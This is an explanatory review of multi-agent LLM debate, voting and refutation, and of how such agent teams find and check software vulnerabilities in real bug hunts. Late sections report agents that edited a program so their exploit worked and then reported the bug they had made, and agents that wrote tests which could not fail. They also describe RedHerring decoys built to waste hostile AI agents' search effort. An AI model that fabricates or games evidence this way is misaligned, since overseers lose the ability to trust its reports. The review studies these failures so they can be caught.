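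Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, though many of the changes were small. All ten groups got worse on common-sense questions, while six of the ten improved on school mathematics. The biggest gain was 5.6 points, and the biggest loss was 12 points, from 40% to 28%, when one Llama agent discussed general exam questions with two Mistral agents.

Agents abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents they would be rewarded only for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce how often they switched from right answers to wrong ones, as one would expect if mentioning a reward in a prompt does not work like actually giving one.

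A single confident agent can also mislead a judge. Wynn and colleagues describe a test by Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna in which one agent calmly stated the true answer to a factual question and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge often chose the false answer with high confidence.

A whole group of agents can also settle on a shared bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses a model from the physics of social behaviour to predict when this happens. It happens once the agents' tendency to conform passes a threshold, which depends on their initial bias and on the randomness of their replies.

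The agents in these experiments were mostly peers who were free to change their minds. Assigning agents to opposing sides should slow their drift toward agreement but does not reliably stop it, as VulTrial's extra rounds showed.

### Spending the same calls on a vote

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared five debate systems, including ChatEval, with a single call that asked the model to think step by step. Each debate system used about six model calls per question. Across 36 combinations of four models and nine benchmarks, no debate system was significantly better than the single call in more than 20% of cases. Sampling several step-by-step answers and taking the most common one usually did better still.

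The gains in earlier papers were probably real, but many came from comparison with a weak baseline. In 34 of 45 comparisons, debate on GPT-4o-mini beat a prompt that didn't tell the model to reason.

Of the five systems, the one most like a trial did especially badly. It uses an "angel" to argue for an answer, a "devil" to argue against it, and a judge. On GPT-4o-mini it scored below a single step-by-step call on all nine benchmarks. On competition mathematics it scored 52%, while the single call scored 73%. If the model gets nearly three in four questions right, a devil that must always object will usually object to a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their critic agree.

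In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, then either voted immediately or debated first. The table shows average accuracy, and its middle column gives the result for the best of nine debate formats.

| Model | One answer | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
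| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote needed five answers per question, while the best debates needed fifteen. But for Qwen, the vote's lead depends on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Both averaged about 73% on the other six benchmarks. Llama's vote still leads by about 2 points without arithmetic. These results show that debate added nothing over a vote, but they are only weak evidence that it did harm.

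Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Each agent starts with some units of belief in each possible answer, and every answer it receives adds one unit to that answer. Suppose 3 of an agent's 5 units support the right answer, so its belief in that answer is 60%. It then receives five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of them are, which leaves the agent with 6 units out of 10, still 60%. A particular debate may raise or lower the agent's belief in the right answer, but the average over many debates stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale. In the real debates, average accuracy per agent did stay almost flat over the rounds.

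Voting, by contrast, raises accuracy. If five agents each independently have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority is right 68% of the time. Discussion beforehand makes their answers more alike, so the vote combines less independent information.

This model's weakness is that its agents count answers and ignore reasons. The case for an attacker assumes that a specific objection is easier to check than to find, and an agent that checked objections would move towards the truth on average. Hu and colleagues prove that debate does amplify correct answers compared with a fixed group of voters. Both proofs can be valid because they make different assumptions about how agents use arguments.

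Choi and colleagues also measured how much a perfect check would add. They locked each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, so that peers could not change it. The Qwen debates then averaged about 82% to 84%, well above the plain vote. This check requires the answer key, which nobody has in practice, but for code an execution test can sometimes replace it.

Bertalanič and Fortuna report in *The Cost of Consensus* that copies of one model in unguided debate often do worse on hard benchmarks than a single copy that corrects itself.

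Nearly all of these experiments tested how well agents answer questions, not how well they find flaws in someone else's answer. Only one of the seven benchmarks in *Debate or Vote* resembles grading, since it asks which of two chat replies people preferred. Some Llama debates beat the vote on it by up to 4 points, but every method scored between 44% and 54%, too close to guessing to support either side. In the CourtGuard tests on harmful replies, opposed roles with a written policy did much better than a plain vote. The evidence for preferring a vote is therefore strong for exam questions but weak for reviewing answers.

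### A second look at the same work

Two experiments by Song Tae-Eun deal directly with reviewing, and neither uses opposed roles. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. In the first, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared reviews from the conversation that had produced the work with reviews from a fresh session that saw only the finished item.

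The fresh session achieved an F1 score of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original conversation. The March version of the paper had claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session, but it disappeared when Song later excluded one run whose records could not be verified. The fresh session still did significantly better than a second review in the original conversation, made with the first review in view, which had an F1 score of only 21.7%. This repeated review caught 23% of the planted errors, compared with 28% for the single review. In a separate experiment, Song found that a second round raised false alarms by 62% without improving recall.

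In the second experiment of *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song Tae-Eun (2026) added reviewers from other developers and compared pairs of reviews. Each reviewer worked alone, and an error counted as found if either review caught it. Two fresh Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors (43%). One Claude review plus one from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%), a significant difference for the same number of calls.

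The second model may have helped because it was different or because it was better. GPT-5.4 caught 64 errors in its single review, and Claude caught 56. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a gap that chance could explain. Claude's results varied between runs, from 56 errors down to 29, and the headline comparison uses the best run. Over all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

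These figures measure only recall. For each item, a fresh Claude review made about three reports that matched no planted error and 1.4 that did. Some of the unmatched reports may have described real errors that nobody had planted, but pooled reviews still need a filter.

### Why a vote misses flaws

Pooling counts an error as found if one reviewer reports it, but a majority vote discards the report unless enough others agree. This difference matters when most judges are lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain and colleagues, 2025), fourteen models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, and most of the models individually recognised less than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

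A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Voting cancels out errors in different directions, but nearly all of these judges erred towards approval. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four of the fourteen judges object. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

The judges' mistakes overlapped heavily. If each of the fourteen caught a given flaw 25% of the time, independently of the others, only 4% of flaws would draw objections from at least half the judges, and 48% would draw objections from four or more. The real figures, 19% and 31%, are much closer together because many judges caught the same obvious flaws and hardly any caught the rest.

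The veto also has drawbacks. Among 1,000 pieces of feedback, it would catch about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones. Choosing four as the threshold also required human-labelled examples. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably did better alone, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejecting 16.2% of the valid feedback. The difference between its recall and false alarm rate was therefore 37 points, compared with 26 for the veto. But among the same 1,000 pieces, it would wrongly reject about 150 valid ones, which may be too many for some uses.

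Jain and colleagues got their most accurate results by estimating each judge's leniency from labelled data and correcting for it. Their estimates of how often a model's feedback was valid were then within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate. This helps a developer choose between models, but it doesn't show which pieces of feedback are wrong.

Enlarging the jury helps less than one might expect, even when its members are usually right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models this using the accuracy p of one judge and the correlation ρ between two judges' successes on the same item. In the model, a judge's chance of being right varies across items, following a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

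If judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five would be right 90% of the time, and a very large jury would almost always be right. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.2, a jury of five would be right 82% of the time, and no jury, however large, would exceed 87.5%. Predictions from this statistical model came within 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy of real juries.

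### What mixing model families buys

Shared errors can persist even when the models come from different developers. Kim and colleagues measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, as Song summarises their result, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among three wrong options.

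Models from the same developer agreed more, but models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Models' errors can overlap even more in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a vote provides no way to identify which one. However, identifying the best model requires some questions with known answers, which voting does not need.

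Song's planted errors are a closer test than exam questions of whether models miss the same flaws in a document. Two fresh Claude sessions both caught 52% of the errors that at least one of them caught. The figure was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model from a different family therefore found somewhat different errors, although a low overlap can also mean that one reviewer found little. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

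Mixing different models has had uneven effects in debates. Zhang and colleagues improved all five of their systems by drawing a model at random from a varied set for each reply, but Wynn and colleagues often found that weaker partners made a stronger model perform worse. In the strict-lenient experiments, no mixed pair graded better than the best lone judge, and a strict Qwen3.5-9B more than doubled Gemma 3 27B's error on essays, from 0.53 to 1.14.

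Much of this disagreement probably stems from how each system combines its models. In a vote or a negotiated grade, a lenient or weak model can cancel out the one that found the flaw. If the models search separately and any report counts, only one family needs to find the flaw. Mixing model families therefore looks more useful for the attackers than for a panel of judges, and the second family should be about as capable as the first. The small labelled sample that Elasky and colleagues recommend for testing a critic would also show how many flaws only the second family finds.

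## Reports from real bug hunts

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in software that is in use, so developers who hunt for bugs with language models must check each report themselves or automate the checking. False reports now arrive faster than people can deal with them. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ended their bug bounty to cut low-quality reports and the work of checking them, according to the security consultancy SRLabs. Agarwal writes that AI-written submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty because the volume of reports had overwhelmed its reviewers.

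Real flaws accumulate too. When Visa released its own scanner, it cited Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities from the first month of Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure important software. Anthropic thinks progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws.

In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group that compared debate with voting) studied 300 bug-hunting runs by Qwen3.8-Flash. Checking a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as much work as thinking of it. In an average run, the model suspected 32 flaws, began checking 24 and abandoned 63% of those checks, so it finished about nine.

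The theorists' assumption that a named flaw is easier to check than to find can still hold, because a suspected flaw doesn't count as found until someone shows that it is real. Anyone who receives a working exploit can confirm it quickly. Most of the effort goes into building the exploit or showing that none can exist.

### Refute-or-Promote, stage by stage

Agarwal's Refute-or-Promote is the best-documented attempt to automate this checking. Over 31 days he applied it to seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. In its final form, it works as follows:

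1. **Preparation.** Agents collect past vulnerabilities in the target and in similar programs, and list the parts of the code that developers have edited most in the past year.
2. **Hunting.** Three or more hunters search separate parts of the program, each with different background material, such as past flaws or a checklist of common bugs. Each must explain why its own finding might not be exploitable. Later hunters learn which earlier reports failed and why.
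3. **Stage A.** One agent argues that the flaw is real. Two refuters, who see only the claim, try to disprove it. The report survives if its advocate has a plausible attack and neither refuter can knock it down with evidence from the code.
4. **Stage B.** Two advocates face three refuters. One refuter sees the full case, one sees only the claim, and one, on a stronger model, sees a partial summary.
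5. **Stage C.** An agent runs the exploit, on a rented cloud machine if necessary. Other agents then challenge the severity rating, which they lowered in 8 of 9 measured cases.
6. **Stage D.** A critic from another model family receives a short summary and a place to start reading, and forms its own view.

An orchestrating agent weighs the two sides after each stage. Agarwal reviews whatever is left and can overrule the agents.

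The system started with about 171 candidate flaws and rejected about 135, or 79%. In the two campaigns that used the finished procedure, on the colour-management library lcms2 and the encryption library wolfSSL, it rejected 25 of 30, or 83%. The whole effort produced four CVEs (entries in the public register of security flaws). Two were in libfuse, which lets ordinary programs create file systems, and one each in lcms2 and OpenSSL. Agarwal also got eight security-related fixes merged without a CVE. He spent about $250 on a model subscription, not counting his own time.

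OpenAI's Codex, the critic from another model family, was most useful on libfuse. It found errors in three of the 19 proposed fixes that Anthropic's Claude agents had approved, and it found three bugs that the Claude reviewers had missed. Across all the campaigns, the critic rejected only about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages.

### Two unanimous mistakes

Agarwal added the execution test after an embarrassing failure on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. His agents reported that a flaw in its code for handling encrypted messages would allow a Bleichenbacher attack. In such an attack, someone who has intercepted an encrypted message sends many altered copies to the software that holds the key. If the software reacts differently when a copy decrypts to correctly formatted data, the attacker can use those reactions to work out the original message.

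The agents assumed that correct formatting meant the software had recovered the message's real key, which is true only of the original message. An altered copy with correct formatting produces a wrong key, so the message fails a later integrity check. The attacker then sees the same error as for bad formatting and has no difference to exploit.

Agarwal writes in his summary that more than 80 agents agreed this flaw was real. In his fuller account, the campaign involved more than 80 agents, and ten dedicated reviewers, including an arbiter on a stronger model, unanimously confirmed the flaw. A separate agent with no memory of the discussion then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which disproved the claim. Agarwal partly blames the mistake on habits carried over from his work on the C++ standard, where the agents could only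 reason about the text.

In lcms2 the agents made the opposite mistake. A hunter had found an integer overflow, in which a calculated size exceeds the largest number the program can store and wraps round to a much smaller one. The reviewers unanimously rejected the report, writing "DO NOT FILE", because they thought triggering the overflow would take a file of at least 174 MB and saw no plausible way to deliver one. Another agent, assigned to search through possible dimensions rather than judge the report, built a 4.8 KB trigger. Agarwal overruled the rejection, and the flaw became CVE-2026-41254.

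In both cases the agents had agreed on a factual claim that a computer could test, but nobody had tested it. Given the work on correlated mistakes, more reviewers would probably have repeated the error. Agarwal suggests adding an agent that tries to revive unanimously rejected reports, but has not evaluated one.

Argument sometimes caught mistakes. Three agents reading the same specification for wolfSSL made the same mistake about byte order, and a stronger model that had not seen their reasoning caught it. On the C++ standard, where there is no program to run, refuters rejected all four false candidates for technical defects. One of these was a deliberate design decision that the committee had recorded only in a changelog.

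### What the rejection rate leaves out

A high rejection rate can't show that the refuters are accurate, because an agent that discarded four in five reports at random would reject about as many as Agarwal's system did. The four CVEs show that some survivors were real, but nobody knows how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real too. Agarwal says he did not measure recall. The lcms2 case shows that at least one unanimous rejection was wrong.

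The 83% figure comes from only 30 candidates, so the underlying rate could be from about two thirds to over 90%. A faulty exploit in the wolfSSL campaign also led to a new rule, so the figure is not a completely clean test of a finished procedure.

The rejection rates for individual stages are not quite consistent. Agarwal estimates that Stage A rejected 63% of candidates and Stage B 42% of the rest. Together these come to about 134 rejections, which leaves almost none for the execution test and the outside critic, although he credits the critic with about five. He assigned the rejections to stages himself after the campaigns, some of which ran in several overlapping waves. The figures suggest that low-effort early refutation accounted for most of the rejections, but they are too rough to compare the stages.

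Agarwal also did not test the system with any part removed. He was the only operator, he has expertise in the field, and he wrote many of the rules as he went. The choice of target may have mattered more than the procedure, since about 15 agents found two CVEs in libfuse while more than 80 found none in Chrome.

### Microsoft's debaters

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, published in May 2026, describes a larger system, code-named MDASH, with more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. Auditors scan the code for suspected flaws. Debaters argue both sides of whether an attacker could reach and exploit each one. Another stage then merges duplicates. Finally, where the type of flaw allows it, provers build and run an input that triggers the flaw.

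Taesoo Kim, who leads the research group behind MDASH, explains the debate in Microsoft's *From research to reality*. When security researchers report a bug, developers often reply that the program is meant to behave that way. One agent therefore plays a defensive developer, and another plays an exploit writer who insists that the bug is worth fixing. If they can't agree, the system keeps the finding but marks it as less certain, and later stages check it more thoroughly. In Refute-or-Promote, by contrast, one refutation based on the code can be enough to reject a report. MDASH's approach should lose fewer real flaws, but it leaves more work for the provers.

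MDASH helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication. Four were critical and could let an attacker run code remotely. In one of them, a service copied a record that contained the address of a block of memory. It then released the block twice, once for the original and once for the copy, which can let an attacker take control. Two network packets were enough to trigger the flaw. The relevant code spanned six files, and another part of the same program handled such a copy correctly.

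Microsoft discusses this flaw under a heading about why single-model systems missed it, and argues that finding it required comparing the faulty copy with the correct one. That is plausible, but the post describes no run in which a single model searched the same code and failed.

Microsoft does report several tests with known flaws:

| Test | Target | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive | 21 flaws planted in an unpublished device driver | 21 found | 0 |
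| clfs.sys | 28 past flaws in a Windows logging component | 96% found | Not reported |
| tcpip.sys | 7 past flaws in Windows networking | 7 found | Not reported |
| CyberGym | 1,507 known flaws in open-source software | 88.45% reproduced | Not reported |

None of these tests isolates the effect of the debate. Microsoft gives no results without the debaters, or for an auditor working alone. The StorageDrive result comes from one run on one small driver, and a system that catches 87% of such flaws would still find all 21 in about one run in twenty.

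The CyberGym score is even less informative about debate. Each task supplies the source code and a description of the flaw, and the system has to build an input that triggers it, so the debaters don't have to decide whether a flaw exists. Microsoft attributes part of the clfs.sys result to the provers, which have a special tool for building valid log files. Microsoft also notes that results on past flaws don't predict how many future ones the system will find.

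Kim reports that a general model with no assigned speciality catches more than half of all the bugs, though these tend to be shallow. The specialists look for particular types of flaw that the general model would miss. Splitting the search in this way, rather than the debate, could account for much of MDASH's recall.

### How other companies challenge findings

Scanners from Anthropic, Google and Capital One also try to refute their own findings. According to the help page for Anthropic's scanning service, *Use Claude Security*, Claude reviews its findings in several stages before a user sees them. The product page, *Claude Security*, says that in this review Claude re-examines each result "to prove or disprove it" and rates its severity and the system's confidence in it.

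The scans run mainly on one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, so a Claude reviewer probably shares some of the hunter's blind spots. Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can return different findings, so one scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. The pages give no recall, precision or false alarm rate.

Google's security consultants at Mandiant use the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, or AVDH. According to Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026), its hunters do little checking because they are meant to produce as many ideas as possible. A confidence filter removes some of these. Several validation agents then assess each remaining idea, and a synthesis agent reads their reasoning and decides whether to confirm the idea, treat it as disproved, or reject it as irrelevant to the program's likely attackers.

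These validators have no assigned sides. To make them consider a wider range of possibilities, Google instead sets their "temperature" high, which makes a model's replies more random. This may reduce identical reasoning, but it doesn't give the validators different training data. A consultant then replays each exploit and discards the findings whose exploits fail.

AVDH led to 12 CVEs in ten months. In one investigation of stolen source code, it found more than 100 real critical flaws in two days. To help the agents miss fewer flaws, Google gives them rules based on its consultants' experience.

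Capital One, a US bank, released its scanner VulnHunter as open source in July 2026. *Announcing VulnHunter* describes a "falsification engine" that looks for unsupported assumptions, gaps in the attack path and conditions that would stop the attack. The bank has used VulnHunter on thousands of its own repositories but has not published accuracy figures.

Schmalbach's *Capital One's Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings* examines the refuter's instructions, which are public. The refuter must give a verdict on every candidate, so it can't just drop one. To reject a candidate, it must cite the file and line that make the code safe. This rule should protect findings about missing checks, the kind that the auditor in AEGIS tended to dismiss as speculation. To reject a claim that a bounds check is missing, for example, the refuter would have to point to the check.

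The same instructions to the refuter include the claim that about 50% of candidates have historically been false. Schmalbach found no data behind that number. Shahriar and colleagues found that judges often change their verdicts when the prompt suggests what to expect, so the number could bias the refuter even if it was once correct. On a codebase where most candidates are real, the refuter might reject too many real ones.

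Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, has published more about how many reports each stage removes. In *Build your own vulnerability harness*, Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas describe hunters that send their findings to a validator, which may only disprove them and can't add its own. A different model then judges the remaining findings again, given information about how each program runs in production.

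The hunters produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another scanner brought the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 reports that were low-risk or concerned the wrong program left 7,245 for engineers to fix. At this later stage, duplicates were a much bigger problem than irrelevant reports, and they would be just as much of a problem if every report were true.

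The validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11% over time. Jones and colleagues credit the agents that study each program before the hunt, which give the hunters better context. If they are right, this preparation prevented many false alarms from reaching the validator. But the rate would also have fallen if the validator had become more lenient.

### The case for running the exploit

The OpenSSL failure is a strong argument for execution tests, which other systems also use. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a model first considers whether an attacker with realistic powers could exploit a suspected flaw. The system then builds a sealed-off environment and tries the exploit there.

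Agents can get such a test wrong, or cheat. In the wolfSSL campaign, an exploit that was supposed to detect leaked data instead detected a value it had computed itself, so it confirmed a leak that wasn't there. Jones and colleagues saw agents edit a program to make their exploit work, then report the bug they had just created. Other agents wrote tests that could not fail, such as one showing that a function meant to execute commands does so.

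Cloudflare runs every exploit against an untouched copy of the code. Before reporting a flaw, a hunter must state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. An ordinary program, not a model, checks that the files named in the report exist. A person can rerun the test, which is usually quicker than following a long argument.

These rules reduce false alarms, but requiring strict proof can also discard real flaws. Proving some bugs requires hardware or software that the agent doesn't have. Cloudflare lets its agents ask for missing tools, and they have made 25,472 requests across 128 repositories, including one for a virtual machine running FreeBSD. Kim says that agents still struggle with side channels, where a program leaks secrets through its timing or other physical behaviour. A system that discards every finding without a working exploit will probably miss side channels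 more often than simple crashes.

### Decoys that use up the search

A failed exploit doesn't prove the code is safe, since a better one might succeed. Zhang and colleagues use this uncertainty to protect programs from hostile bug hunters. Their system, RedHerring, plants harmless code that looks vulnerable to waste an agent's time.

Each decoy copies the structure of a real vulnerability. Outside input appears to reach a dangerous operation, but the path contains a condition that no input can satisfy. For example, it might require a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. No such number exists, because squares leave only the remainders 0, 1, 4, 7, 9, 15, 16 and 18.

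With 21, an agent could try every case, so RedHerring uses the product of two very large primes instead. The defender knows the primes and can use them to confirm quickly that the condition has no solution. The agent sees only the product, which is believed to make it too hard in practice to decide whether a solution exists.

Zhang and colleagues tested RedHerring on 70 versions of code from 33 open-source projects, with five decoys in each. Five models each had up to three hours per version, with and without decoys. The decoys reduced the number of real vulnerabilities found by 38.7% to 60.4%, depending on the model. Agents devoted 31% to 52% of their output to the decoys, and the models that devoted more also had larger drops in real vulnerabilities found.

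Warning an agent about decoys helped only partly. With a warning in both cases, Qwen3.8-Flash, the model that decoys hurt most, still found 37.2% fewer flaws in code with decoys than in code without them. It also found fewer flaws in decoy-free code when warned, presumably because it dismissed some real flaws as decoys. In one run, the model identified a path as a possible decoy but kept returning to it and submitted five exploits that didn't work.

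The decoys worked best when they looked dangerous and were hard to rule out. Extra code alone did not explain the loss of real findings. When Zhang and colleagues inserted harmless code with no apparent vulnerability, the agent spent more output on it than on some weakened decoys but lost fewer real findings.

The experiment counted a vulnerability only if an exploit crashed the program, so the decoys could not produce false findings. Instead, they caused agents to miss real flaws by using up the time for checking them. Ordinary code that looks suspicious but is safe could have a similar but milder effect. A quick refuter might save some of that time, if it doesn't also reject real flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested single agents without separate refuters, so their results don't show whether dividing the roles would help.

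### What a lone model might have found

Field reports are convincing evidence that these systems find real flaws. Microsoft had to patch Windows, and the maintainers of libfuse, lcms2 and OpenSSL had no obvious reason to accept the reported bugs unless they were real. A model also can't get these results by memorising the answers, as it could on a benchmark.

But none of the reports shows what a lone model would have found at the same cost, and lone models do find serious flaws. Agarwal cites Google's Big Sleep, a single-agent system without an adversarial critic. It found a vulnerability in the database software SQLite before attackers exploited it. He also cites Sean Heelan, who used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel.

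Better models make it even harder to tell how much dividing the roles helps. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla shipped 271 extra security fixes in one release of Firefox after using Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average. A company that adds a debate stage and a new model at about the same time can't tell from its bug count which of them helped.

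Repeated search would be a harder baseline to beat than a single pass. Before building the full system, Jones and colleagues found that one run of their auditing instructions caught only about half of the bugs that several runs caught together. In the finished system, each extra pass over thinly covered code costs about half as much as the first hunt. Spending the debaters' budget on another search might therefore find more flaws, as long as the same execution test followed.

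PentesterLab (2026), summarising an Anthropic study of multi-agent systems, warns that agents converge too easily and fail to share decisive evidence. In the study, two search approaches also turned up surprisingly different bugs, which suggests that a fair comparison should consider which flaws each method finds as well as how many.

Such a comparison would give the same code, budget and execution test to a lone model and to a team split into hunters, debaters and refuters. The lone model could use its whole budget on repeated searches, while the team would share its budget among the roles. Google already has suitable test programs. Its consultants built these unpublished programs with planted flaws to test AVDH, and confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit each flaw. They run AVDH on the programs before every major release, but Google hasn't published the scores or a comparison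 with a single agent.
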